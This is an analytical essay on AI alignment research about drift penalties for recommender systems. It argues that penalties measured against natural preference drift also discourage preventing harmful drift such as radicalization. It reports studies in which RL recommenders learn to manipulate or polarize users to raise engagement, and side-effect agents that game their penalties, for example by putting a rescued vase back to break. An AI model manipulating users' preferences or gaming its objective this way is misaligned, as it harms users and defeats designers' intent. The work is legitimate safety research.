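# Preventing harmful preference drift when an AI is penalized for departing from natural drift

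## Natural drift and the penalty for departing from it

People's preferences change over time even without artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that chooses what people see, such as a social media recommender, can change them further. To stop such systems from manipulating users, researchers have proposed a drift penalty, which lowers a system's score when a user's preferences depart from their natural drift, the course they would have followed without the system. This penalty is a problem when the natural drift is itself bad for the user, as with a slide into extremism or addiction. A system that slows the slide also moves the user off that course, so it incurs the penalty.

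Suppose Irene has started to read about politics on a social platform, where her brother and several of his friends share extremist posts. On a plain feed, which lists every post chronologically with no AI choosing among them, she would be reading mostly extremist material within a year, and would have come to want it. If the platform replaces the plain feed with a recommender, the recommender might speed up her slide toward extremism or take it further, which is amplification. It might make little difference. Or it might slow, stop or reverse the slide, for example by placing other reporting next to her brother's links, which is prevention.

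Human preferences normally change even without AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026) gather much of the evidence from psychology and economics in *Constructive Alignment*. Values differ between generations, depending partly on how economically secure people were when young. Adolescents respond strongly to rewards and to their peers, while older adults put more weight on emotional stability and close relationships. Hunger and scarcity make people more likely to choose immediate relief. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A penalty on every change in preferences would therefore punish a recommender for changes it did not cause. This is why its effect is measured against how the user's preferences would have changed anyway.

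### Why a recommender gains by shifting preferences

The simplest recommenders pick whatever the user is most likely to click next. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a platform aim for long-term engagement instead. An RL system tries out actions and settles on those that bring the most reward over a series of steps. Platforms have been moving toward RL for years. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, noted that Facebook had begun to build RL into its systems, and *RecoMind* (2025) offers a method for converting existing recommenders to RL at web scale. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for Pinterest that add up the saves, long clicks and further browsing that follow a recommendation. One of these rewards is based on the observation that people stay with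 the site partly because it helps them "build connections to new use cases over time", and not only because it serves tastes they already have. There is nothing sinister in that, but it means the system can be rewarded when what users want changes.

What Irene reads today will partly shape her opinions tomorrow, and those opinions will affect what she clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew this as a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's hidden opinions, the opinions affect her later clicks, and the clicks supply the reward. They use the term user tampering for a policy that changes users' opinions in order to raise later engagement. In their simulation of political content, a standard RL algorithm called Q-learning consistently learned to do this without being programmed to. It polarized the simulated users with its early recommendations, because content that matched the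 polarized opinions then drew clicks more reliably.

Some preferences produce more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two possible reasons: the platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in several. As a moderate, Irene might read a long article one day and ignore the feed the next. As an extremist, she might click on the same sort of post every morning. A recommender with a long enough horizon therefore has an incentive to make her an extremist, even if her moderate self would have disapproved.

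*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy example. At each step, a recommender can show a man conspiracy theories or do nothing. He starts out averse to them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every later step adds another 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. The problem is that each step is scored by the preferences the man has at that step, so the total includes approval that the system produced by changing him.

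They also prove a more general result for a deterministic setting with two possible sets of preferences, where the person's preferences can change from the original set to the other but not back. If the average reward per step that the system can earn after the change exceeds the best average it can earn without the change by some fixed margin, then for a sufficiently long horizon every optimal policy changes the person's preferences. Intuitively, any reward lost in making the change is lost only once, while the system gains the margin at every step afterward, so over enough steps the gain outweighs any finite loss.

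A shorter horizon helps less than one might expect, because it removes some incentives to influence people but exposes others. Clickbait is the standard example. It earns a click now but erodes the user's trust in later recommendations, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead will not. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

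The evidence above comes from small models and simulations, so it doesn't show how much of this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. We can be more confident that the incentive exists, since it follows from how long-term engagement rewards work.

### The general form of the penalty

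The drift penalty takes its form from research on side effects, meaning the unwanted changes an agent makes to parts of its surroundings that its reward leaves out. A robot whose reward mentions only the box it must carry has no reason to walk around a vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the usual remedy as a single objective:

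R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

The state of the world at step t is sₜ, and R_spec is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline bₜ is the state against which the designer measures the agent's effect, typically the state that would hold if the agent followed a default policy such as doing nothing. The literature uses "doing nothing" in more than one sense. The deviation measure d quantifies the gap between the actual state and the baseline, and the weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much task reward the designer will give up to keep that gap small. If λ is near zero, the agent can cause side effects with almost no penalty. If λ is large, the agent may do best by not acting at all, especially where small actions have large effects.

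The argument for this objective is that a designer can describe a task fairly well but cannot list everything in the world that ought to stay as it is. Lindner and colleagues adopt an observation from Shah and co-workers that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to be for the worse. The size of a change then serves as a rough substitute for its harm. Lindner and colleagues also insist that the baseline should represent a safe policy, and they give cases where inaction is not safe, such as an agent in charge of a car on a motorway, which causes a crash by doing nothing.

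A drift penalty replaces the state with the user's preferences and uses her natural drift as the baseline. With this natural-drift baseline, only departures from that drift count as the system's effect. As before, designers don't have to list all the good and bad ways a person's tastes might develop, which would be impossible. But the assumption that the baseline is a safe default carries over less well, because somebody put the living room in order, while nobody arranged for Irene's opinions to go where they were going. Her natural drift is just what happens on a plain feed with her brother in it, so treating it as safe needs a separate argument.

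### Safe shifts and the distance from them

Carroll and colleagues built the first worked-out version for recommenders. In their paper, a "safe shift" serves as the baseline: a way for preferences to develop that the designer is willing to trust. They list a few shifts that seem unlikely to be very bad and treat large deviations from those as suspect, without claiming to know which changes in preferences are good.

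A user's preferences at step t are represented by a vector uₜ of numbers measuring how much the user cares for each of several features of content. An item of content is a vector xₜ over the same features. Engagement with the item is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their numbers feature by feature and adding the results. In two dimensions, with every vector of length one, this product is the cosine of the angle between preference and item. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

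Write vₜ for the preferences that the user would have had at step t under a safe shift. The distance between the actual course and the safe one is then

D(u, v) = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ ]

where E stands for the expected value. In words: take the items that the user chose from what the recommender showed her, score them by her actual preferences, score the same items by the preferences she would have had, subtract, and add up over all steps. A recommender does well on this measure if the safe version of the user would have liked those items as much as the actual user does.

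Unlike an ordinary distance, D is a signed difference that can fall below zero, and how much of a shift it registers depends on the items Irene chooses. Suppose that her preferences now point to 90° but would have pointed to 0° under the safe shift. If she picks an item at 90°, it scores 1 under her actual preferences and 0 under her safe ones, so the step adds 1 to D. An item at 45° scores 0.71 under both and adds nothing, although her preferences are still 90° from the safe ones. An item at 0° adds −1. Carroll and colleagues say that other formulas could easily replace D.

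They use two safe shifts. The first holds the user's initial preferences u₀ fixed for the whole period, so D grows when a recommender exploits any movement away from them. They call this proposal very crude, because people routinely change their minds without anything having gone wrong. The second, their version of natural drift, is meant to allow for such changes.

They base their ideal of natural change on an imaginary "omniscient" user who has full agency over how her preferences develop. She can access and take in all existing content, so she isn't limited to a small, slanted selection. Since no such user exists to collect data about, they substitute a random recommender, which shows content without regard to the user or to any goal. They define natural preference shifts as the changes a user would go through with that recommender. The random recommender still shows users only a selection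 of the content, but it doesn't steer them.

Two years later Carroll and colleagues gave a more abstract definition, which assumes that the AI system has an action that amounts to doing nothing. They define the natural evolution of a person's preferences as the probability distribution over the ways those preferences could develop if the system always took that action. The system influences the person if its own policy produces a different distribution. Carroll and colleagues admit that it is hard in practice to say what doing nothing would be.

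These definitions give different results for Irene. With no recommender, she gets the plain feed, sees her brother's posts and slides. With a random recommender, she sees extremist posts in proportion to their share of everything on the platform, which may be tiny, so her slide may be slower or fail to start. An omniscient Irene would also have read every reply and rebuttal, and might never have slid. Her slide is natural drift in the plain sense, because it would happen without the AI system's influence. Whether a given drift penalty treats it as natural depends on what the designer uses to stand in for the world without that influence. If the designer could compute the omniscient version, there would be some reason to think that baseline was good for her, but there is much less reason to think so of the random recommender.

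### From the distance to a training objective

The full objective subtracts both distances from engagement, with weights ν₁ and ν₂ in the role of λ. If nₜ stands for the preferences under natural drift, it reads

Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ ] − ν₁ D(u, u₀) − ν₂ D(u, n)

Each D contains the engagement term xₜ · uₜ, so the terms can be collected step by step into

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) xₜ · uₜ + ν₁ xₜ · u₀ + ν₂ xₜ · nₜ

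As long as the two weights add up to less than one, dividing through by the first coefficient changes nothing about which policy is best. What began as a penalty has become a sum of three engagement scores for the same items: one by the preferences the user has, one by those she started with, and one by those she would have had under natural drift. In their experiments Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds D to the reward instead of subtracting it. Their derivation has the minus sign, so the plus looks like a misprint.)

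Training on this objective requires knowing what this particular user would have come to prefer under a recommender she never used. No platform has this knowledge directly, so the method estimates it from records of past interactions. A neural network learns to predict a user's next preferences from what she saw and chose before. Because preferences can't be observed, the network learns from choices. A fixed formula, the choice model, converts predicted preferences into predicted clicks, and training corrects the network when the predicted clicks are wrong. A related network uses later clicks to infer the preferences the user probably had at the start, and a third predicts how those preferences would have changed under the random recommender. The designer can then train a new recommender on simulated users and compute the penalty at each step, before any real person uses the system.

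### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users, because testing the measure requires comparing it with users' true preferences. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. All users started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and content was spread evenly around the circle. The rule for how preferences changed came from a model in economics. At each step, users tended to adopt preferences they expected to be convenient, weighing what they liked now against what they would enjoy if they liked something else. They expected future feeds to resemble the most common items in the present one, so a recommender could pull them towards a kind of content by filling the feed with it.

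The researchers also gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences. Users chose less randomly around 80° and much less randomly around 270°, and a user who chooses predictably is easier to engage. Under the random recommender, users stayed fairly spread out and drifted towards 80°, the nearer of the two. Unpenalized RL drove them to 270°, where it could get more engagement, and clustered them tightly there. A one-step recommender, trained to optimize only for the next click, had the same effect but more weakly.

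They generated 10,000 records of ten steps each for the learned user model, using 7,500 to train it and 2,500 to check it. To test the penalty without errors from that model, they first ran everything with "oracle" access, in which the recommender trained directly on the simulated users and the evaluation used those users' true dynamics. The figures below are from the oracle condition and are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

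| Items scored by | One-step, no penalty | RL, no penalty | One-step, penalty | RL, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under natural drift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL earned the most engagement but came out worst on everything else. Its natural-drift score was −1.09, meaning that users who had drifted naturally would on balance have disliked the items the converted users were choosing. With the penalty, the natural-drift score rose to 4.57 and the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. D, which is engagement minus the natural-drift score, fell from 8.58 to 0.71. Under penalized RL, engagement minus the initial-preference score was −0.93, so the chosen items suited users' starting preferences better than their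 current ones. Because D is signed, a negative distance like this counts as better than zero.

The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of close to 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. A designer under commercial pressure could shrink the loss by lowering ν₁ and ν₂ until the penalty had little effect.

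The result also held when the recommender was trained on the learned model instead of with oracle access. A penalized RL recommender trained only on the learned model scored 15.52 on the true sum, against 3.36 for its unpenalized counterpart. The learned model ranked the policies in the right order, but its estimates of their scores were less reliable. It put the natural-drift score of the oracle-trained, unpenalized recommender at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09, which means that users on their natural course would have disliked the feed. The training data was also favourable, since half of the records came from a recommender that behaved like the random one four-fifths of the time. It is an open question whether anyone can estimate natural drift this well in real users.

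No drift in the simulation counted as harmful. The angles stand for no particular content, so 80°, where users drifted on their own, is neither good nor bad. Carroll and colleagues ask what it would mean if the circle were a political axis, but their concern is the recommender's push towards 270°, and they say only that this higher-engagement position is not necessarily desirable. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a drift penalty can keep a recommender close to the natural course when engagement would be higher elsewhere. It does not test whether harmful drift can be prevented, because the simulation included neither a natural drift that leaves users worse off nor a policy that slows it.

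### What the method's designers warn against

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is conservative. Any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will penalize some policies that are in fact safe. They accept this because they prefer to be cautious when they don't know which shifts are safe. The method can penalize helpful shifts as well as harmless changes of taste, since a recommender that helped Irene out of her slide would also produce a shift that appears on no list.

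They also warn that a system that only minimized the distance from users' initial preferences would actively work to keep those users as they were. As a hedge, they add up three scores. None of the three captures what is good for the user, but together they at least give changes in preferences a nonzero value, whereas engagement alone gives them a value of zero. The scores can conflict when a user's natural drift is long, because initial and natural preferences end up far apart and an item that scores well by one may score badly by the other.

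Another limit is that uₜ stands for whatever drives the user's choice at the moment, and Carroll and colleagues concede that the model is poorly suited to long-term preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe human preferences as layered, from passing wants to goals, commitments and values that can conflict with those wants. If Irene would regret becoming an extremist, the regret presumably comes from the slower layers. A single vector of momentary taste doesn't represent those layers, so neither the penalty nor the natural drift it refers to can reflect that she would reject this drift.

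By 2024, Carroll and colleagues had turned the idea into two cleaner objectives. The first scores each action by the preferences the person would probably have had at that moment under natural drift, much like the third score in the earlier experiment. The second maximizes engagement under current preferences, but requires the system to leave the whole natural course of preferences unchanged. This requirement was so strict that in most of their small examples the only acceptable policy was to do nothing. They write that both objectives give up on AI that helps a person do better than her natural course. Under the first objective, a recommender that could stop Irene's slide would gain nothing by doing so, because it would still be scored by the preferences she would have had after sliding. The second objective would not allow the recommender to stop the slide.

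## Why the penalty also falls on prevention

A drift penalty discourages a recommender from slowing Irene's slide if four things are true:

1. Some natural drift is harmful.
2. The AI system could slow it.
3. The baseline contains the harmful drift.
4. The deviation measure registers how far the user's preferences are from the baseline, but not whether the difference is good or bad for her.

A system that slows a harmful drift therefore moves the user away from the baseline, which lowers its score. If only the penalty counted, the system would have scored higher by not intervening. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting one of the four claims or showing that the penalty can be small enough not to matter.

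### Harmful drift and the power to slow it

One real case is enough to show that some natural drift is harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) distinguishes several ways preferences change, including learning, reflection and drift. If Irene changes her mind because she has learned something, her new preferences are better informed than her old ones, but if her preferences merely drift, the new ones are no more informed or rational. This doesn't make drift harmful, but it removes one reason to presume it is an improvement.

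Some drifts go against what people want for themselves. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people plan to wait for a larger reward and then reverse the plan as the choice approaches, and that they persist in failing courses of action because they have already invested in them. Both tendencies occur without AI. Kanwal and Tran also note that public health workers treat the desire to smoke or take drugs as partly a product of misinformation and addiction, and therefore consider it legitimate to try to change that desire.

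Researchers who use natural drift as a reference point mostly accept that it can be harmful. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the natural course of preferences is not guaranteed to be "perfect". Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but insufficient where people's preferences are already on a harmful course, such as toward discrimination, addiction or violence. They write that intervention may then be required to preserve a person's agency. If whatever a person comes to want without an algorithm's influence were right for her by definition, there would be nothing wrong with an addiction that no algorithm helped cause, and few people believe that.

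If a recommender couldn't slow a particular slide, the penalty would do no damage, because there would be no prevention to discourage. Whether it could is an empirical question, but anyone who proposes a drift penalty already thinks that recommenders can change what people want. A recommender that can push Irene further along can probably also hold her back to some extent, although it may be easier to push her the way her brother is already pushing than to pull against him.

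Simulations give this only a little support. In the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalized RL recommender completely overrode the users' natural drift, but only because the simulated users followed a rule that allowed it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) found that simulated users' preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. They then trained a recommender on a path-specific objective, which ignores whatever the system gains by changing users' preferences. Preferences drifted more slowly than when the recommender had an incentive to change them. This is weak evidence for prevention, because the recommender may only have stopped adding to the drift, without holding back the part that would have happened anyway.

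### A baseline that contains the slide

A natural-drift baseline includes the bad changes along with the good ones. A stand-in such as the random recommender might leave out Irene's slide by accident, and then the penalty would not apply to preventing it.

A designer could also choose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with minimal intervention. Suppose the baseline for Irene were the feed a conscientious newspaper editor would have put together for her. She might not slide on that feed, and then a recommender that let her slide would be the one penalized. This is a valid way to reject the third claim. But somebody would have to decide how a good editor would have shaped Irene's opinions, and designers turned to natural drift to avoid judgments of that kind.

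Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in physical safety. In their example, a car on a highway crashes if the agent driving it does nothing. This is a particular problem for the stepwise inaction baseline, which at every step compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Doing nothing at any moment on the highway may cause a crash. They add that the initial inaction baseline, under which the agent does nothing from the start, can be just as unsafe if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. An agent that steers safely then departs from a baseline in which the car crashes, so the intact car counts as a side effect.

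Irene is in much the same position as the moving car. By the time the recommender replaces her plain feed, her brother and his friends have set her on a course, and doing nothing leaves her on it. The comparison is imperfect because a driver has accepted responsibility for the car, while a platform may deny accepting any for Irene's politics. But that difference concerns what the platform owes her, and her natural drift would not be a safe reference even if it owed her nothing.

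For tasks like driving, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe to use as the baseline. They admit that this takes time and isn't always feasible, and they call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem. The problem is harder for preferences because experts on politics disagree about which opinions a person would be better off holding, while everyone agrees that a crash is bad.

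### A measure that ignores direction

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a designer can choose the deviation measure separately from the baseline. They describe a family of measures that compare how much value is available in the baseline state and in the actual state. If d is the baseline value minus the actual value, one can penalize the absolute difference |d|, which counts gains and losses alike, or the truncated difference max(d, 0), which counts only losses. So a designer can take the direction of change into account, as a one-sided penalty on preference change would.

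In their main example, though, it is easy to tell whether a change is a loss. The value measures the agent's ability to reach other states of its environment, so a lower number means that some state has become harder or impossible to reach. A number for Irene's interest in extremist posts has no such built-in meaning. Someone has to decide that a rise is bad for her, and a standard distance between two sets of preferences doesn't include that decision.

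Kanwal and Tran, for example, propose comparing a person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and capping both the difference at any step and the total over time. They suggest measuring the difference with ordinary distances between vectors or between probability distributions. They write that they are concerned about large or rapid shifts "especially when they leave the person worse off", but neither cap depends on whether the person is worse off.

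### The slide in numbers

On a scale from 0 to 1, Irene's interest in extreme content starts at 0.2 and naturally rises by 0.1 a step, reaching 0.7 after five steps. A recommender that prevents this drift holds her interest to 0.3, and one that amplifies it raises her interest to 0.9. The final distance from natural drift is therefore 0.4 under prevention and 0.2 under amplification.

| Recommender's effect | Final interest | Distance from natural drift | Distance from starting value | Sum of both |
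|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prevention | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Amplification | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With the natural-drift baseline, the penalty for prevention is twice the penalty for amplification. The penalty grows with the distance from natural drift, and the recommender that kept Irene's preferences close to where they began moved them further from that baseline than the one that worsened her drift.

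Adding up the distances at every step still penalizes prevention more than amplification. If each recommender changes Irene's interest at a constant rate, prevention raises it by 0.02 a step and amplification by 0.14. The distances from natural drift then add up to 1.2 for prevention and 0.6 for amplification. A cap of the kind Kanwal and Tran propose, set at a total of 1, would permit the amplification and forbid the prevention.

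The two-to-one ratio depends on the numbers chosen. A gentler prevention that left Irene at 0.6 would incur a penalty of 0.1, less than the penalty for the amplification. But any amount of prevention is penalized, and the penalty can grow with the severity of the slide. On a scale that ends at 1, the penalty for amplification here can be at most 0.3, while the penalty for returning Irene to 0.2 would be 0.5. If her natural drift had taken her to 0.9, the penalty would be 0.7 for full prevention and at most 0.1 for amplification.

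Measuring the penalty from the starting value reverses the order. Prevention now has the smallest penalty, 0.1, and doing nothing has a penalty of 0.5. But this baseline penalizes every change, so it would also reward a system for keeping someone in a bad state that she was about to leave. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues gave the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

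Summing both distances gives prevention and doing nothing the same penalty. Between 0.2 and 0.7, moving away from one end brings Irene equally closer to the other, so the sum is always 0.5. The sum deters amplification, which gets a penalty of 0.9, but gives the recommender no reason to prefer Irene at 0.3 to Irene at 0.7. Putting more weight on the starting value would break the tie in favour of prevention, but it would also favour keeping Charlie's unhealthy thoughts.

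### The same slide under the recommender measure

In a simple case, the measure D that Carroll and colleagues built for recommenders in 2022 gives the same figures, even though it scores the items a user chooses and can fall below zero. This suggests that the results don't depend on reducing Irene to a single number and using a crude distance.

Let Irene's preferences be a pair of numbers, the first for ordinary reporting and the second for extremist posts. She starts at (1, 0). Natural drift would take her to (0.6, 0.8) and amplification would take her to (0, 1), while prevention keeps her at (1, 0). All these vectors have length one. Suppose also that the recommender always shows her the item that exactly matches her actual preferences, so that engagement is 1 in every case. At the final step, D subtracts from this 1 the score that the same item would have received from the Irene who drifted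 naturally:

- Doing nothing: 1 − (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0
- Prevention: 1 − (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 0.4
- Amplification: 1 − (0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.2

Prevention again receives twice the penalty that amplification does. This is because the measure gives credit for items that Irene would have liked after drifting naturally, even though prevention is meant to stop that drift. By then she would have scored extremist posts at 0.8 and ordinary reporting at 0.6, so an extremist feed gets more credit than a moderate one.

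Because D is signed, a recommender could cancel the penalty for prevention, but only in a self-defeating way. It could keep Irene's preferences at (1, 0) and show her the item at (0.6, 0.8), which her drifted self would have liked best. She would score it 0.6 and her drifted self would score it 1, so D would be −0.4. The recommender would get this negative value by filling a moderate user's feed with mostly extremist material. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users come to prefer what they expect to see in their feeds, so she would probably not stay moderate for long.

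The paper's full objective also includes D measured from the user's initial preferences, which makes it better than the one-number example suggests. This second distance is 0.4 for doing nothing, 0 for prevention and 1 for amplification, so the two distances add up to 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Doing nothing and full prevention tie again, but the points between them now have lower totals. If the recommender holds Irene halfway, at about (0.89, 0.45), each distance is about 0.11 and the sum is about 0.21. With equal weights, as in the paper's experiments, the objective therefore favours slowing Irene's drift over doing nothing.

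This is a point in favour of the combined penalty, but it comes from the geometry of D. D grows slowly at small angles and faster at larger ones, so two medium gaps add up to a smaller penalty than one wide gap. The arithmetic is the same if the two ends are swapped, so that someone starts at (0.6, 0.8) and would naturally recover to (1, 0). The recommender would then do best by stopping her recovery halfway.

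### Whether a smaller weight would solve it

One reply is that the penalty is only one term in the objective, so the designer can reduce its weight λ if it discourages prevention too much. Krakovna and colleagues defend penalties over strict prohibitions on similar grounds. They want a robot to walk around a vase but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the small gain from a shorter path, while the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

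Irene's case is different. Suppose amplification gives the recommender g more engagement than doing nothing, and the penalty is λ times the final distance from natural drift. With the distances in the table, the penalty is 0.2λ for amplification and 0.4λ for prevention. Deterring amplification requires λ to be greater than 5g, which makes the penalty for prevention greater than 2g. Prevention would then be worth doing only if it raised engagement by more than twice as much as amplification does.

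Choosing a weight below 5g makes prevention cheaper, but amplification then pays. Let h be the extra engagement that prevention earns over doing nothing. The recommender will choose prevention over amplification only if

h − 0.4λ > g − 0.2λ, or equivalently h > g + 0.2λ.

Without a penalty, the recommender would choose prevention only if h exceeded g, and each increase in λ widens the margin required. So if the recommender chooses prevention under this penalty, it would also have chosen it without one.

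Gentler prevention avoids this result because it incurs a smaller penalty than amplification. Holding Irene at 0.6 incurs a penalty of 0.1λ, which is just over 0.5g when the weight λ is just above 5g. But the recommender still has to make up that penalty with extra engagement, and a moderate Irene may well engage less than an extremist one. If prevention produces no more engagement than doing nothing, no positive weight makes it the better choice. Breaking eggs to make an omelette can be worth the penalty because the designer rewards omelettes. An objective of engagement minus a drift penalty doesn't reward prevention, so the designer would have to add a term that does.

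Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant. An AI system earns reward for the plant's output and is penalized for the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the system has an incentive to choose the toxic reaction. A high penalty weight keeps the plant from running, while with a lower one it may release toxic waste. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tuning the weight is not a satisfactory solution, because the penalty measures the wrong thing.

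They also say that designers usually find a weight by starting high and reducing it until the system behaves as desired. Even when a good weight exists, the range of useful values can be very narrow, and a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from a system that does nothing to one that is unsafe. With Irene, no good weight exists if prevention earns no extra engagement. Above 5g the recommender lets her slide to 0.7, and below 5g it takes her to 0.9.

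## Interference, offsetting and prevention

Researchers who work on side effects encountered a version of this problem before anyone proposed penalizing changes in preferences. Krakovna and colleagues say that an agent interferes when it stops a change in its environment that it did not cause, and offsets when it undoes the results of its own earlier actions. A recommender that slows Irene's slide is offsetting it in the everyday sense, but in this literature it is interfering, because her brother and his friends caused the slide. The recommender may later offset its own action by taking back the help it gave her.

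### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid-world test for each behaviour, in which the agent moves one square at a time. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action. A hungry person at the end will eat it when it arrives, so the agent ought to leave it alone. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way.

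Whether the penalty leads the agent to interfere depends partly on the baseline. Under a starting-state baseline, the designer compares the world with how it was when the agent began. If a person then eats a dish of sushi, the penalty increases even though the agent never touched the dish. The agent can avoid this by taking the person's food away.

The initial inaction baseline removes that motive. It compares the outcome with a world where the agent has done nothing since the start, and the person eats the sushi in that world too.

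In the vase test, a belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it off. But if the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. The intact vase is therefore a departure from the initial inaction baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. So the agent takes the vase off, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break.

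The stepwise inaction baseline was introduced to prevent this kind of offsetting. It replaces only the agent's last action with inaction and keeps everything before it. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the baseline also contains an intact vase. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, in the same step that earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back on the belt.

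On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. They then compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state, so the agent receives the penalty when it lets go.

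### Which penalties failed

Krakovna and colleagues tried all three baselines with three deviation measures. Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state from the actual state and from the baseline state, then averages the differences. Attainable utility does the same with a set of reward functions in place of states. The discounted versions treat a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while the undiscounted versions consider only whether the agent can get there at all.

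| Deviation measure | Failed the sushi test with | Failed the vase test with |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | No baseline | Initial inaction, if discounted |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Initial inaction, unless undiscounted and counting only losses |
| Attainable utility (discounted only) | Starting state | Initial inaction if counting gains and losses; mixed results if counting only losses |

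For each combination, they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best one, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

Unreachability passed the sushi test only because the belt moves on, so the agent can never restore the starting state and the penalty stays at its maximum whatever the agent does. The measure also failed another test under every baseline, as the agent pushed a box into a corner and could not retrieve it. Undiscounted relative reachability passed the vase test for a better reason. An agent that has taken the vase off the belt can still put it back, so no state has become unreachable. If the measure counts only losses, the rescue incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

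Every measure passed both tests with the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues recommended at the time. But to pass the sushi test, an agent must not interfere with a change it didn't cause. A designer who chooses a baseline because it produces this behavior is therefore discouraging the agent from preventing harmful changes.

### Irene on the belt

In both the sushi and vase tests, an object on a belt will be gone or broken when it reaches the end unless the agent intervenes. But people want the sushi eaten and the vase kept whole. None of the penalties accounts for this difference. In the vase test, the task reward does, because the agent receives it for intervening.

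Irene's preferences are also changing on their own. If she is gradually losing interest in celebrity gossip and taking up gardening, a recommender that prevents the change is doing something like taking away her sushi, but if she is sliding into extremism, preventing it is more like saving the vase. A starting-state baseline, which treats her initial preferences as the reference, encourages the recommender to prevent both changes. The natural-drift baseline, which is the initial inaction baseline applied to preferences, discourages it from preventing either.

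*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. A side-effect term creates an incentive to interfere if some policy scores better than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero and only the side-effect term is left. If the term penalizes an ordinary distance from natural drift, doing nothing has a penalty of zero and no policy can beat it, so there is no incentive to interfere.

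The recommender penalty that Carroll and colleagues designed can reward interference. Their measure D can fall below zero, so a recommender can score better than it would by doing nothing. Their combined penalty was also lower when the recommender held Irene halfway along her slide than when it left her alone, which is an incentive to interfere by the 2020 definition. That incentive is also the only reason the combined penalty left any room for helping her.

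The 2020 paper starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other things done in the same place later, so the agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the sushi test, an agent with this reward alone took the sushi off the belt in every episode, since a future task might involve sushi. The agent never did this when a baseline filtered out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

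An AI system that protected Irene's future options in this way would have a reason to slow her drift toward extremism, because an extremist may lose friends and jobs that a moderate would keep. The filter removes that reason, since she would have lost those friends and jobs by default.

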